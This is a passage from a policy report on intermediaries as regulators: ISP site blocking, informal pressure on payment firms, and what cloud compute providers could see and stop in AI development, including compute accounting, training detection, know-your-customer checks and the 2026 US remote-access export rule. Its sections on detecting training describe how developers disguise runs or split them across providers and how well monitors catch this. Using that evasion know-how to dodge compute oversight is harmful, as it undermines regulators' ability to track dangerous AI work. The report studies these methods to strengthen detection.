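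A court's involvement does not guarantee that everyone affected gets a hearing. A 2021 court order let LaLiga and Telefónica send ISPs weekly lists of pirate sites to block without notifying the court first, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In February 2026 a Spanish court ordered two VPN companies, whose services can help users get around blocks, to block 16 websites. The court did not hear the companies and gave them no right of appeal, according to ThaiCERT's *Spanish Court Orders NordVPN and ProtonVPN to Block LaLiga Piracy Websites* (2026).

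### Watching customers

A company may have to look at what its customers do to find wrongdoing. OONI found that somebody was intercepting encrypted connections on the network of Digi, another Spanish ISP. When a browser opens an encrypted page, the website presents a certificate that proves its identity. OONI's volunteers on Digi's network instead received a false certificate for 7,334 addresses, which hosted 10,759 domains, so they had reached a machine between them and the website.

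The certificate proves that a machine intercepted customers' connections, but not that anybody read or stored what they sent. The machine may have been only a crude way to block pages, and browsers normally warn users about such certificates. But if a customer ignored the warning, the machine could read whatever they then sent, including a password.

Intermediaries can sometimes enforce rules without inspecting their customers' private data. In the Delft trials, the ISP relied on outsiders' reports of infections, so it did not have to read its customers' traffic. This works only for activity that outsiders can see, so it is less useful for a cloud company asked to monitor private AI workloads.

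### Pressure without a law

If a government orders a company to drop a customer, either of them can challenge the order in court, but the customer may never learn of an official's private request. According to Bridy, documents that WikiLeaks later published show that staff of US lawmakers had pressed Visa and Mastercard directly. Amazon also stopped hosting WikiLeaks' documents without a court order.

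Bridy argues that copyright and trademark owners obtained through informal pressure what they could not get from courts or Congress. Perfect 10, a publisher of erotic photographs, sued Visa and Mastercard for handling payments to websites that sold stolen copies, but a federal appeals court ruled for the card companies in 2007. In 2010 and 2011, members of Congress introduced three bills that would have required payment companies to stop serving foreign pirate sites. None became law, and two provoked large public protests.

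Meanwhile, the White House's intellectual property office was encouraging payment companies to do much the same voluntarily, which Bridy calls regulation by "arm-twisting". American Express, Discover, Mastercard, PayPal and Visa accepted "best practices" dated 16 May 2011, which became the basis for the RogueBlock complaint scheme. When a researcher asked for records of the negotiations, the office identified more than 60 documents and at first withheld them all.

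Tusikov's *Revenue Chokepoints* similarly argues that non-binding agreements with payment and advertising companies put into effect controversial parts of the Stop Online Piracy Act, one of the failed bills. These companies have wide discretion over what counts as inappropriate, so they may cut off lawful sites by accident or on purpose.

But the companies may not have needed much persuading. Mastercard testified in favour of the Stop Online Piracy Act, and the White House office believed most companies already considered it bad business to serve infringing sites. The agreement was also milder than the bills, since it was not legally binding and did not interfere with the domain name system. Still, the threat of legislation probably had some influence. At a hearing in 2013, Representative Mel Watt said the debate over the Act had made some companies more willing to negotiate.

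American courts can review some informal pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. A customer still has to discover the pressure and show that it went beyond persuasion, which is difficult when the only evidence is in private correspondence.

### Do large companies gain from enforcement?

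Relying on a few large companies may also make it harder for smaller ones to compete. If a monitoring system costs EUR 1 million a year, an ISP with 10 million customers pays EUR 0.10 per customer, while one with 100,000 customers pays EUR 10. Some rules, such as Visa's capital requirement for banks that take on high-risk merchants, exclude small companies altogether.

Website hosting is already concentrated. *A First Look at the Consolidation of DNS and Web Hosting Providers* (Wang, MacMillan and colleagues, 2021) examined the 10,000 most popular websites in October 2021. Five companies (Cloudflare, Amazon, Akamai, Fastly and Google) hosted the home pages of about 62 percent of them, and 41 percent used only Cloudflare or only Amazon for their name servers. Wang and colleagues warn that this concentration gives a few companies control over online speech, and note that Amazon and Cloudflare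 have shut down websites at their own discretion.

The study does not show that enforcement caused this concentration. Large hosting companies also attract customers because they make websites fast, easy to set up and harder to attack. A market of small companies would not necessarily have fewer infections, since large ISPs had slightly fewer infected machines per subscriber than small ones. The stronger concern is that a government that depends on a few companies for enforcement may become reluctant to let competition weaken them.

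### Do the proposed safeguards work?

Critics have proposed a clear standard of wrongdoing, notice to the people affected, a right of appeal, published figures, and action at the narrowest level that works. The evidence on these proposals is uneven.

The payment companies' 2011 agreement has a weak standard and a weak appeal process. Once a brand owner complains, the merchant has to produce "credible evidence" of its innocence, and the company that cut it off also reviews the decision. Bridy notes that a payment company can cut off a merchant it believes to be innocent if the brand owner agrees to cover any legal costs. Bridy recommends review by a neutral third party, which a separate American agreement on file-sharing offered to broadband customers before any penalty took effect. No merchant had disputed a complaint by October 2012, possibly because the complaints were accurate or because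 merchants saw no point in appealing to the company that had cut them off.

The walled garden studied in 2018 is better evidence that notice and a quick remedy need not weaken enforcement. Customers who released themselves from a first quarantine had removed the infection almost as often as those whom staff released. This approach suits people who do not know that their machine is infected, but criminals would release themselves and continue the abuse.

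The case for publishing records is strongest in Italy, where Piracy Shield requires ISPs to block reported addresses and domains within 30 minutes. The regulator refuses to publish the full list. Prado's *Live-Event Blocking at Scale* describes how researchers checked a leaked copy with official lookup tools. The copy contained 10,918 addresses in June 2025, and the researchers confirmed that the blocks affected more than 500 active websites unrelated to streaming. Affected domains typically stayed blocked for months, and many owners did not know about the blocks.

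A public list would help outsiders find such mistakes, but somebody still has to correct them. The Italian regulator has reversed some blocks. According to *Standing up for the open internet* by Cloudflare, which opposes the system, the regulator has also extended it to VPNs and global domain name services despite evidence of overblocking.

Time limits shorten the harm. Most Spanish ISPs lift their blocks soon after a match, whereas an Italian block can outlast the pirate's use of the address and affect the next customer who rents it. But time limits don't reduce the number of sites a block affects. Prado therefore recommends blocking domain names first, which would have spared nearly all of the 18,592 domains behind the Squarespace address. This may become harder as more websites adopt Encrypted Client Hello, which hides the domain name from the ISP. Asking the hosting company to remove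 the stream is even more targeted, but LaLiga cites a study in which only 11 percent of its notices led to a suspension.

Payment companies have limited their action by country more successfully. In 2006 Visa and Mastercard stopped all payments to AllofMP3, a music shop that was legal under Russian law at the time. Under the 2011 agreement, they would have cut off only payments from US account holders, so the shop's Russian customers could have kept buying.

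Having to pay compensation for mistaken blocks could give rights holders a reason to find out who else uses an address before asking an ISP to block it. Van der Sar reports that two bills introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 would let courts order ISPs to block foreign pirate sites. The DEFEND IP Act would make judges consider the effect on lawful material and let affected sites ask for changes, but would not compensate those sites. The American Copyright Protection Act would offer them up to $250,000 if the rights holder caused the error.

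## What could compute providers see and stop in AI development?

The companies discussed so far mostly dealt with plainly harmful activity, such as phishing or card fraud. Compute providers would help govern the building and running of powerful AI models, which is usually lawful. To train a model, a developer feeds it huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Using the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together, and many developers rent these chips because data centres are expensive to build.

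### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a compute provider could fill four roles in AI regulation.

| Role | Example | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Keep thieves from copying a model's weights | Good against ordinary attackers, inadequate against states |
| Record keeper | Record how much compute each customer used, so that investigators can trace a model after an incident | High, since providers already keep such records |
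| Verifier | Check whether a customer has reported a training run that the law requires it to report | Likely for very large runs |
| Enforcer | Refuse chips to a developer that lacks a required licence | High for a whole account, but blocking one particular model would require access to the customer's code or data |

Security protects the developer, so both companies have a commercial reason to provide it. The other roles require a provider to check on its own customers, which it has much less reason to do unprompted.

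A provider could enforce rules without closing an account, by slowing a workload or pausing it during an investigation, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment. Heim and colleagues also separate verification from enforcement. A provider that finds a violation could leave the response to the regulator, and a regulator could order a cut-off based on intelligence the provider never had.

### What the bill and the hardware reveal

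Providers already collect a lot of information for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues based this account on privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, IP addresses | Yes | Often |
| Billing data | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
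| Hardware readings | Power use, traffic between machines, chip activity | Mostly, although only some providers record chip activity | Partly, but the work becomes slower |
| Contents of the workload | Code, training data | No | Not applicable |

Compute providers can tell from billing data whether a customer could have trained a large model, and hardware readings can suggest whether it did. Neither source shows the model's training data or purpose, so a provider could not easily tell a dangerous model from a harmless one of the same size. To do so, the provider would need the customer's code or data, which providers normally promise not to inspect.

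Confidential computing might allow some checks without that access. The customer's code and data run in a sealed part of the processor that the provider cannot read. The hardware can produce a signed statement about what happened inside, and the provider or a regulator can check the signature without seeing anything else. A developer might use this to prove that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, or that it did not train on a particular dataset. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that hardware-backed reports would give more confidence that the readings came from the chips in question.

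By 2024, nobody had fully tested these techniques in commercial use. They also make the provider's job harder, because the customer decides what to reveal and the provider can see less than before. A regulator would therefore have to require the proofs. Even then, proof that one training run left out a dataset would not show whether other runs on other machines used it.

### Counting the compute

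A provider can estimate how much computation a customer has used with a simple formula:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An operation is a single calculation, usually an addition or multiplication. Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40 percent of it (its utilisation) for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip then performs about 3 × 10^21 operations, and 10,000 chips perform about 3 × 10^25. In the same 90 days, about 32,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked.

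Heim and colleagues give a higher figure, around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 34 percent utilisation over the same period, which looks too high. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision often used for training, so the formula gives about 38,000 chips.

A provider that has only the bill must assume how much of the chips' peak speed the customer used. The 10,000 chips would perform 2.3 × 10^25 operations at 30 percent of peak speed and 3.9 × 10^25 at 50 percent. The peak speed is also uncertain, because chips work faster with less precise numbers and some developers train large models that way. Measurements from the chips would narrow the range.

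The total computation a customer uses is an upper limit on any single training run, because the customer may have used the chips for several things. Egan and Heim (2023) note in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that developers try out many versions of a model, so the total can be two to four times what the final run needed. A customer that used 10^26 operations may have used only 2.5 to 5 × 10^25 of them to train the final model.

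A threshold of 10^26 operations would catch any developer that trains a very large model from scratch with one provider, along with some that train smaller models. It would miss a developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses little compute for anything else. It would also miss a developer that adapts an existing model with a little more training, because the new developer's count starts from zero.

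### Can a provider recognise training?

A customer with 32,000 chips may be using them to serve millions of users rather than to train a model. Workload classification means working out which kind of task a customer is running.

In a large training run, power use rises and falls in a recognisable pattern, about once a second, because the chips repeatedly calculate how the weights should change and then exchange their results. Inference is less regular because requests of different lengths arrive all the time.

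In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) describe software that identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy without seeing any code or data. It used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other tasks on nine types of chip.

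The software also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training. When most customers are honest, false alarms could outnumber real cases. If 10 of 1,000 large workloads declared as inference were really training, the software would flag about 30 that were inference and at most 10 that were training. A provider could reasonably ask flagged customers for an explanation, but not cut them off.

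A customer may also disguise its training. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate disguise. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise. For each family, they trained a classifier on the others and tested it on the one left out. It detected most families more than 90 percent of the time, but the hardest only 43 percent of the time. In that case, the person hiding the training had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

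Disguised training that ran across several chips was detected at least 99.6 percent of the time. This is encouraging because the training that regulators care about uses thousands of chips. But the largest test used eight chips, so the result may not hold for a cluster of 32,000.

Rahman and Tajdari also argue that training is physically hard to hide because it takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text. This difference is of limited use to providers because they do not know how much text a customer has processed, so high energy use could also come from a busy inference service. Repeated changes to the weights in a chip's memory would be a more direct sign of training, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that a method for monitoring them could take up to three years to develop.

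### When the data centre's operator is under suspicion

A cloud provider takes readings from its own machines, so a customer cannot easily forge them. But if the company under suspicion runs the data centre itself, it could send the regulator false readings. Two studies from 2026 therefore measured power from outside the chip.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. The four methods they tried for disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. With a 69 percent slowdown, a developer would need more than three times as many chips to finish in the same time. The study covered only one chip, and inspectors would need physical access to install such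 probes.

A single meter for a whole data centre would be more practical. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated one and searched its readings for the repeating pattern that training produces. When the operator did not disguise the training, their method detected at least 96 percent of runs within five minutes, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87 percent of disguised runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, training with this disguise took roughly two to four times as much compute to get the same result.

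These figures come from simulated power data, and data from a real data centre may be messier. The method detects a rhythm in power use, so another task with a similar cycle would also trigger it. Still, the results suggest that hiding a large training run from an outside meter would be expensive, and most expensive for the largest runs.

### Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme

Detecting that a customer is training a large model is of limited use if nobody knows who the customer is. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers to run know-your-customer checks, modelled on those in banking, on customers whose compute use passes a threshold. They suggested initially setting the threshold at about the amount used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so that the checks would affect only a handful of developers.

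The provider would confirm the company's registration, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least a quarter of it or has substantial control. It would ask what the compute was for and check whether later use matched the answer. It would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs could include being on a US restricted list, having an unclear source of funding, or requesting far more compute than leading models normally need.

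Most customers of this size negotiate their orders in advance, so the provider could usually do the checks before the work began. For the rest, it would count the hours each chip was in use and issue warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, a customer using 32,000 chips would get these warnings after 45 and 72 days. If the customer had not passed the checks by day 90, when it would reach the threshold, the provider would end its access. A government that has allowed the sale of a chip cannot end the buyer's access, because it has no practical way to get the chip back.

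Egan and Heim acknowledge that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify and that shell companies can hide the real owner. Since few customers would be involved, they suggest that government staff investigate some of them directly. They also want meaningful penalties for providers that neglect the checks, citing the example of US banks. Banks widely ignored a reporting law that took effect in 1972, and reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

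### If training becomes cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold gradually stops covering the models it was meant for. Egan and Heim propose reviewing the threshold regularly and lowering it if necessary.

A compute threshold works only for a while. If the compute needed for a given level of capability halved every year, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take about 3 × 10^24 after five years, which 1,000 chips could perform in 90 days. Lowering the threshold to match would cover many more customers, and the scheme would lose the advantage of burdening only a few large companies.

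Heim and colleagues reply that new capabilities and their risks are likely to appear first in the models that use the most compute. If so, a high threshold could still give governments early warning of a dangerous capability, though it could not stop others from reproducing it later with less compute.

### If a customer uses several providers

A customer might divide its work among several providers so that none sees all of it. This is easier when more providers have enough chips. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the dominant cloud companies. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, which they considered enough for a large training run. But if each chip needs about 1.1 kilowatts, as in the model by Kimpson and colleagues, 10 megawatts would power only about 9,000 chips. These would take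 more than ten months to perform 10^26 operations, so the number of data centres that could reach that total in 90 days was probably much smaller. The estimate also dates from 2023, so it is a poor guide to current capacity.

Heim and colleagues argue that a new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep its use below the threshold at each. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, this is a good argument for a run of 10^27, but a developer could keep a run of 1.5 × 10^26 below the threshold by splitting it between two providers.

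Providers would therefore need other ways to notice work that is split among them. They could record how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, because a customer with 32,000 chips stands out even if it leaves after a month. They could also compare customer lists, using cryptographic methods that show two companies which customers they share without revealing the others. Competitors that exchange such information may need reassurance that they are not breaking antitrust law.

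Rahman and Tajdari write that Seferis and Fist argued in 2025 that providers can detect training split across them if each can recognise training on its own chips. That condition may be hard to meet, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classification becomes less accurate when training is split this way. The comparison would also miss any provider that did not take part, including those in countries without such rules.

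### If the danger needs little compute

Egan and Heim accept that specialised models which needed little compute already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and that their scheme would not catch them. Lowering the compute threshold far enough to include these models would bring in so much information about ordinary customers that the few important cases would be hard to find. Egan and Heim would leave these risks to other safeguards, such as intelligence work on known groups.

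A threshold on training compute would also miss someone who steals a large model's weights, because the thief would not need to repeat the training. Here the provider's role as securer matters more than its role as verifier. Heim and colleagues considered ordinary cloud security almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers, who are among the most likely to attempt such a theft.

### Constitutional limits on looking inside

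A government might order compute providers to inspect their customers' data to find out what a model is for. Lu argues that this could violate the US Constitution in two ways.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, and it applies to a private company only when the company acts as the government's agent. Several courts have held that technology companies that chose to scan for images of child abuse were not government agents, even though the law required them to report what they found. By the same reasoning, a compute provider could probably report a training run that it already knew about. If it began inspecting data only because a law required it, a court might treat it as the government's agent.

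Fourth Amendment protection also depends on the type of information. People generally lose it for business records they share with a company, such as the telephone numbers they dial. Lu expects courts to treat the number of chips and hours a customer uses similarly. Encrypted data are different because the customer has tried to keep even the provider out. Courts have not settled whether the Fourth Amendment protects encrypted data in cloud computing, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption cannot by itself create a constitutional expectation of privacy.

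Workload classification is harder to categorize legally because it infers what a customer is doing from routine readings. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they measured the heat coming from a house. That decision depended largely on the special protection of homes, and a compute provider would be reading its own equipment, so classification is probably easier to defend legally than inspecting data. But the line between usage figures and private content becomes less clear as software extracts more information from the figures.

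Lu's other argument rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts usually allow the government to demand plain commercial facts, such as the date and size of a training run. A duty to report whether a model could be used for cyberattacks is more constitutionally doubtful, because the provider would have to make a judgement it may have no basis for. And if customers hold the only encryption keys, a provider might have to write software to get around its own protections, which Lu considers compelled speech.

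This last claim is less certain than the argument about searches. American courts have protected computer code that expresses ideas, but many distinguish it from code that only performs a function, and software for unlocking data may be mostly functional. A court nearly decided the question in 2016, when the FBI demanded that Apple write software to bypass the security of a gunman's iPhone. The FBI then got into the phone another way, so the court never fully resolved it.

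Lu proposes limiting reporting to objective usage figures and developing proofs that do not expose the underlying data. This would avoid most of the constitutional problems but give regulators less useful information, because the figures that are easiest to collect may not be the ones most closely related to danger.

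## What must compute providers do by law, and how do they compare with ISPs and banks?

Lu's usage figures would show a regulator how much compute a customer had used. The main US rule on rented compute, in force since 19 November 2026, depends more on where the customer has its head office. It is an export control meant to stop companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes from renting chips they are not allowed to buy.

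### From identity checks to export licences

The first US plans for checking cloud customers were aimed at foreign hackers who were renting American servers. In January 2021, President Trump's Executive Order 13984 told the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for the companies to also report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to carry out both orders. It would have required providers to collect details such as a customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses, and to identify the people who really owned a corporate customer.

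When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed the basis for the reports on AI training but not for the identity checks. In December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still calling on the government to make customer screening compulsory, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers amid rising security* (2026). That suggests the 2024 proposal never took effect.

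Export law also left a gap for rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, advised in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia.

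The Biden administration tried to control where chips went. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and also controlled the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Congress considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require a licence for remote access itself. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but it also needs Senate approval. The November rule does not depend on the bill. BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which it also cited as its authority for skipping the usual notice and comment, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips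 abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

### How the November 2026 rule works

The rule controls rented compute by putting conditions on the chips. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide significant compute to a company headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or to one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Country Group D:5 is a list of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea. If a data centre takes on such a customer after receiving the chips, its owner or operator may need the licence instead. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS decides applications case by case.

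"Significant" means an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s.

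That threshold is low by the standards of the largest models. At 40 percent utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, while 32,000 would take 90 days. But the threshold is easy to apply because it is based on capacity rather than completed operations. A provider can check it when signing the contract, without estimating how heavily the customer will use the chips.

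These invented cases show what the data-centre control covers. All the chips are H100s that a supplier has exported from the United States.

| Customer and use | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company rents 1,000 chips in Malaysia to train a language model | Yes | Above the threshold, with headquarters in China |
| Its Singapore subsidiary rents the same chips | Yes | The ultimate parent is in China |
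| Chinese company rents 500 chips in each of two linked data centres | Yes | The rule adds linked data centres together |
| Chinese company rents 500 chips in each of two unconnected data centres | Apparently not | Each is below the threshold |
| Chinese online shop uses 1,000 chips to recommend products | No | The rule exempts commercial recommender systems |
| French company rents 30,000 chips in France to train a model that helps users design weapons | No | Neither the company nor a parent has headquarters in a listed country |

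The last case shows how much the rule differs from a safety regulation. A licence depends on the customer's nationality and the quantity of chips, and nobody has to test the model or report what it can do. BIS does cite dangers that also worry AI safety researchers, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

Identity checks are still central to the rule, because a company's name may not reveal who owns it. BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. A provider can't protect itself by failing to ask, because knowledge in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer that awareness from a deliberate refusal to look at the facts.

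The exemption for recommender systems may be harder to enforce. A social media company trains its recommender systems on the same kinds of chips that it could use to train a language model, and a provider that sees only the bill cannot tell which it is training. Software that recognises training from power readings would not be enough to distinguish them, since both uses involve training.

The rule's effect on data centres inside the United States is also unclear. BIS writes that the rule covers data centres "wherever located", but the licence applies to exporting chips, re-exporting them or transferring them within a foreign country. Chips that never leave the United States seem to fall outside it. If so, a Chinese company could face fewer obstacles renting 1,000 chips in Virginia than in Malaysia.

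A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because BIS sees an unusually high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is one reason for the concern. Johnson cites reports of deals worth $12 billion between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this part if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor.

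Another 2026 rule requires chip buyers to check their own users. BIS allows some chip exports to China if, among other conditions, the final recipient uses "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). The recipient has the most to gain from ignoring this duty, and US officials may find it difficult to inspect a data centre in China.

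### Objections and first responses

BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026; "Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan's outlet that this had never happened before with a BIS rule. BIS must interpret the rule but may know less than usual about what its drafters intended. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

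Providers have a stronger complaint about how the rule treats earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about their legal status "contestable", and BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014 supported them. In June 2026 BIS had also told genuine data centre operators that its latest guidance did not require them to stop using their chips until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). If BIS now penalised companies for old contracts, it would be punishing them for relying on what it had told them.

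Bitdeer AI Cloud, part of a Singapore-based company, was one of the first providers to respond publicly. It blocked IP addresses in the Group D:5 countries from its chip rental and AI model services and strengthened identity checks on all customers, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (2026).

The block is a poor match for the rule. A Chinese company's office in Singapore would get through, as would anyone in China using a residential proxy. A student in a listed country who wanted to rent a single chip would lose access, even though the threshold is about 750 chips. Payment companies do something similar when they refuse a whole category of customers because checking each one costs more. The identity checks are more useful because they can uncover a customer's parent company, which matters under the rule.

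### Microsoft's case for wider checks

Microsoft wants compute providers to check customers' identities for safety as well as export control. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes that providers determine who is obtaining "frontier-scale compute", who ultimately controls it, and whether later activity suggests evasion or serious misuse. Governments would agree on common minimum checks so that customers could not simply choose the country with the weakest ones. Microsoft also wants laws letting governments restrict access to compute if a capability became too dangerous.

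Microsoft's proposal is close to Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme, but it would extend the checks to people who seek special access to a model's most dangerous capabilities. That would help with customers who need little compute because someone else has already trained the model.

Smith argued that the checks would also add a layer of protection around open-weight models, which anyone can download, The News International reports. The developer of such a model can't cut off a user, so the company that rents out the chips may be the only one that can. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two ordinary servers with eight chips each could hold it. A check designed for customers with thousands of chips would miss someone who rented those 16, and lowering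 the threshold to catch them would cover a great many ordinary businesses.

Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, sees Microsoft's proposals as "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". The suspicion is reasonable, since Microsoft rents out compute, develops models and can afford a large compliance department. But the burden looks small if checks are limited to very large customers. A customer with 750 chips would pay about $13 million a year at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. If a thorough investigation cost $20,000, even a small provider could afford it. The criticism is more serious if the checks extend to customers who rent a few chips for a week.

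### Europe and China

The European Union places the main duties on the developer. Under its AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, and the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The Act doesn't require cloud companies to check whether their customers have notified the Commission. Cloud companies must secure their systems and report serious incidents under NIS2, the directive that also requires registrars to verify domain owners. These cybersecurity duties don't depend on what a customer trains.

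China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies that provide network access, domain names and some other services to establish their users' real identities, and large Chinese cloud companies ask customers for identification. These checks make customers easier to trace after an incident, but the identity rule does not require a provider to measure how much compute a customer uses or report a training run. A provider that knows only its customers' names could do little to help a regulator find the largest AI projects.

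### The five tests applied to compute providers

The table applies the five tests introduced at the start to three kinds of intermediary. The market shares for compute are 2025 estimates by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm.

| Test | ISPs | Acquiring banks | Compute providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the harm | 50 ISPs had over half of the world's spam sources | Three banks handled over 95% of spam for three types of goods | Amazon (about 30%), Microsoft (20%) and Google (13%) lead the cloud market, but their share of dangerous AI work is unknown |
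| Ability to see and stop it | Can quarantine customers but depends on outside reports | Can close accounts, but merchants disguise what they sell | Can cut off chips and measure their use, but cannot easily see a model's purpose |
| Replacement cost | Low, since new infected machines cost cents or less in bulk | High, unless the merchant has a backup account | High for tens of thousands of chips, low for a few dozen |
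| Reason to act | Weak | Strong once the card network threatens fines | Weak for safety, strong where US export law applies |
| Cost to innocent people | Hours or days without internet access | Lawful sellers lose their income | Businesses and their users lose services that run on the chips |

The market shares are a rough guide at best, because they measure spending on all cloud services, including ordinary websites and storage, and leave out chips that companies buy for their own use. Specialised firms such as CoreWeave also rent out large numbers of AI chips. The supply of these chips is more concentrated, since Nvidia dominates it.

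### Why compute providers resemble banks

The best argument for the parallel is that large compute customers would find it hard to replace their provider. A customer that loses access to 32,000 chips must find another data centre with that many free and about 35 megawatts to run them, at the 1.1 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier. Far fewer companies can offer this than can offer a web server for $30 a month. The customer also can't hide behind a hacked home computer, because it has to sign an expensive contract.

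Keeping 32,000 spare chips as a backup would also be expensive, at about $1.5 million a day if each chip costs $2 an hour, whereas a spare merchant account, like those 33Drugs kept, costs little to leave unused.

Developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model so that they can resume after a fault, and these copies would also limit the loss if a provider cut them off. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could move a 14-terabyte copy in just over three hours. A developer cut off halfway through a 90-day run would then lose the time it took to find new chips, but not the first 45 days of work. A provider could cause more damage by also freezing the saved copies, much as high-risk payment processors sometimes keep a merchant's money.

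Chip suppliers could also put pressure on compute providers, much as card networks did on banks. Visa could discipline a bank in Azerbaijan because the bank needed to stay in its network. A data centre in Malaysia similarly needs new chips every few years, and the November rule lets BIS threaten its future supply. This gives the United States influence over providers it could not otherwise regulate. No supplier had similar power over all ISPs.

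### Where the comparison fails

Several leading AI developers do not need an independent compute provider. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, and xAI built one in Memphis. Other developers depend on suppliers with a financial interest in their success. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and supply it with compute, and Microsoft has done the same with OpenAI. An acquiring bank may value the fees it earns from a large merchant, but it rarely owns part of the business.

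This matters most when the provider acts as verifier, because Google would be reporting on its own training runs. A government could use outside power meters instead, but it would then be regulating the developer directly.

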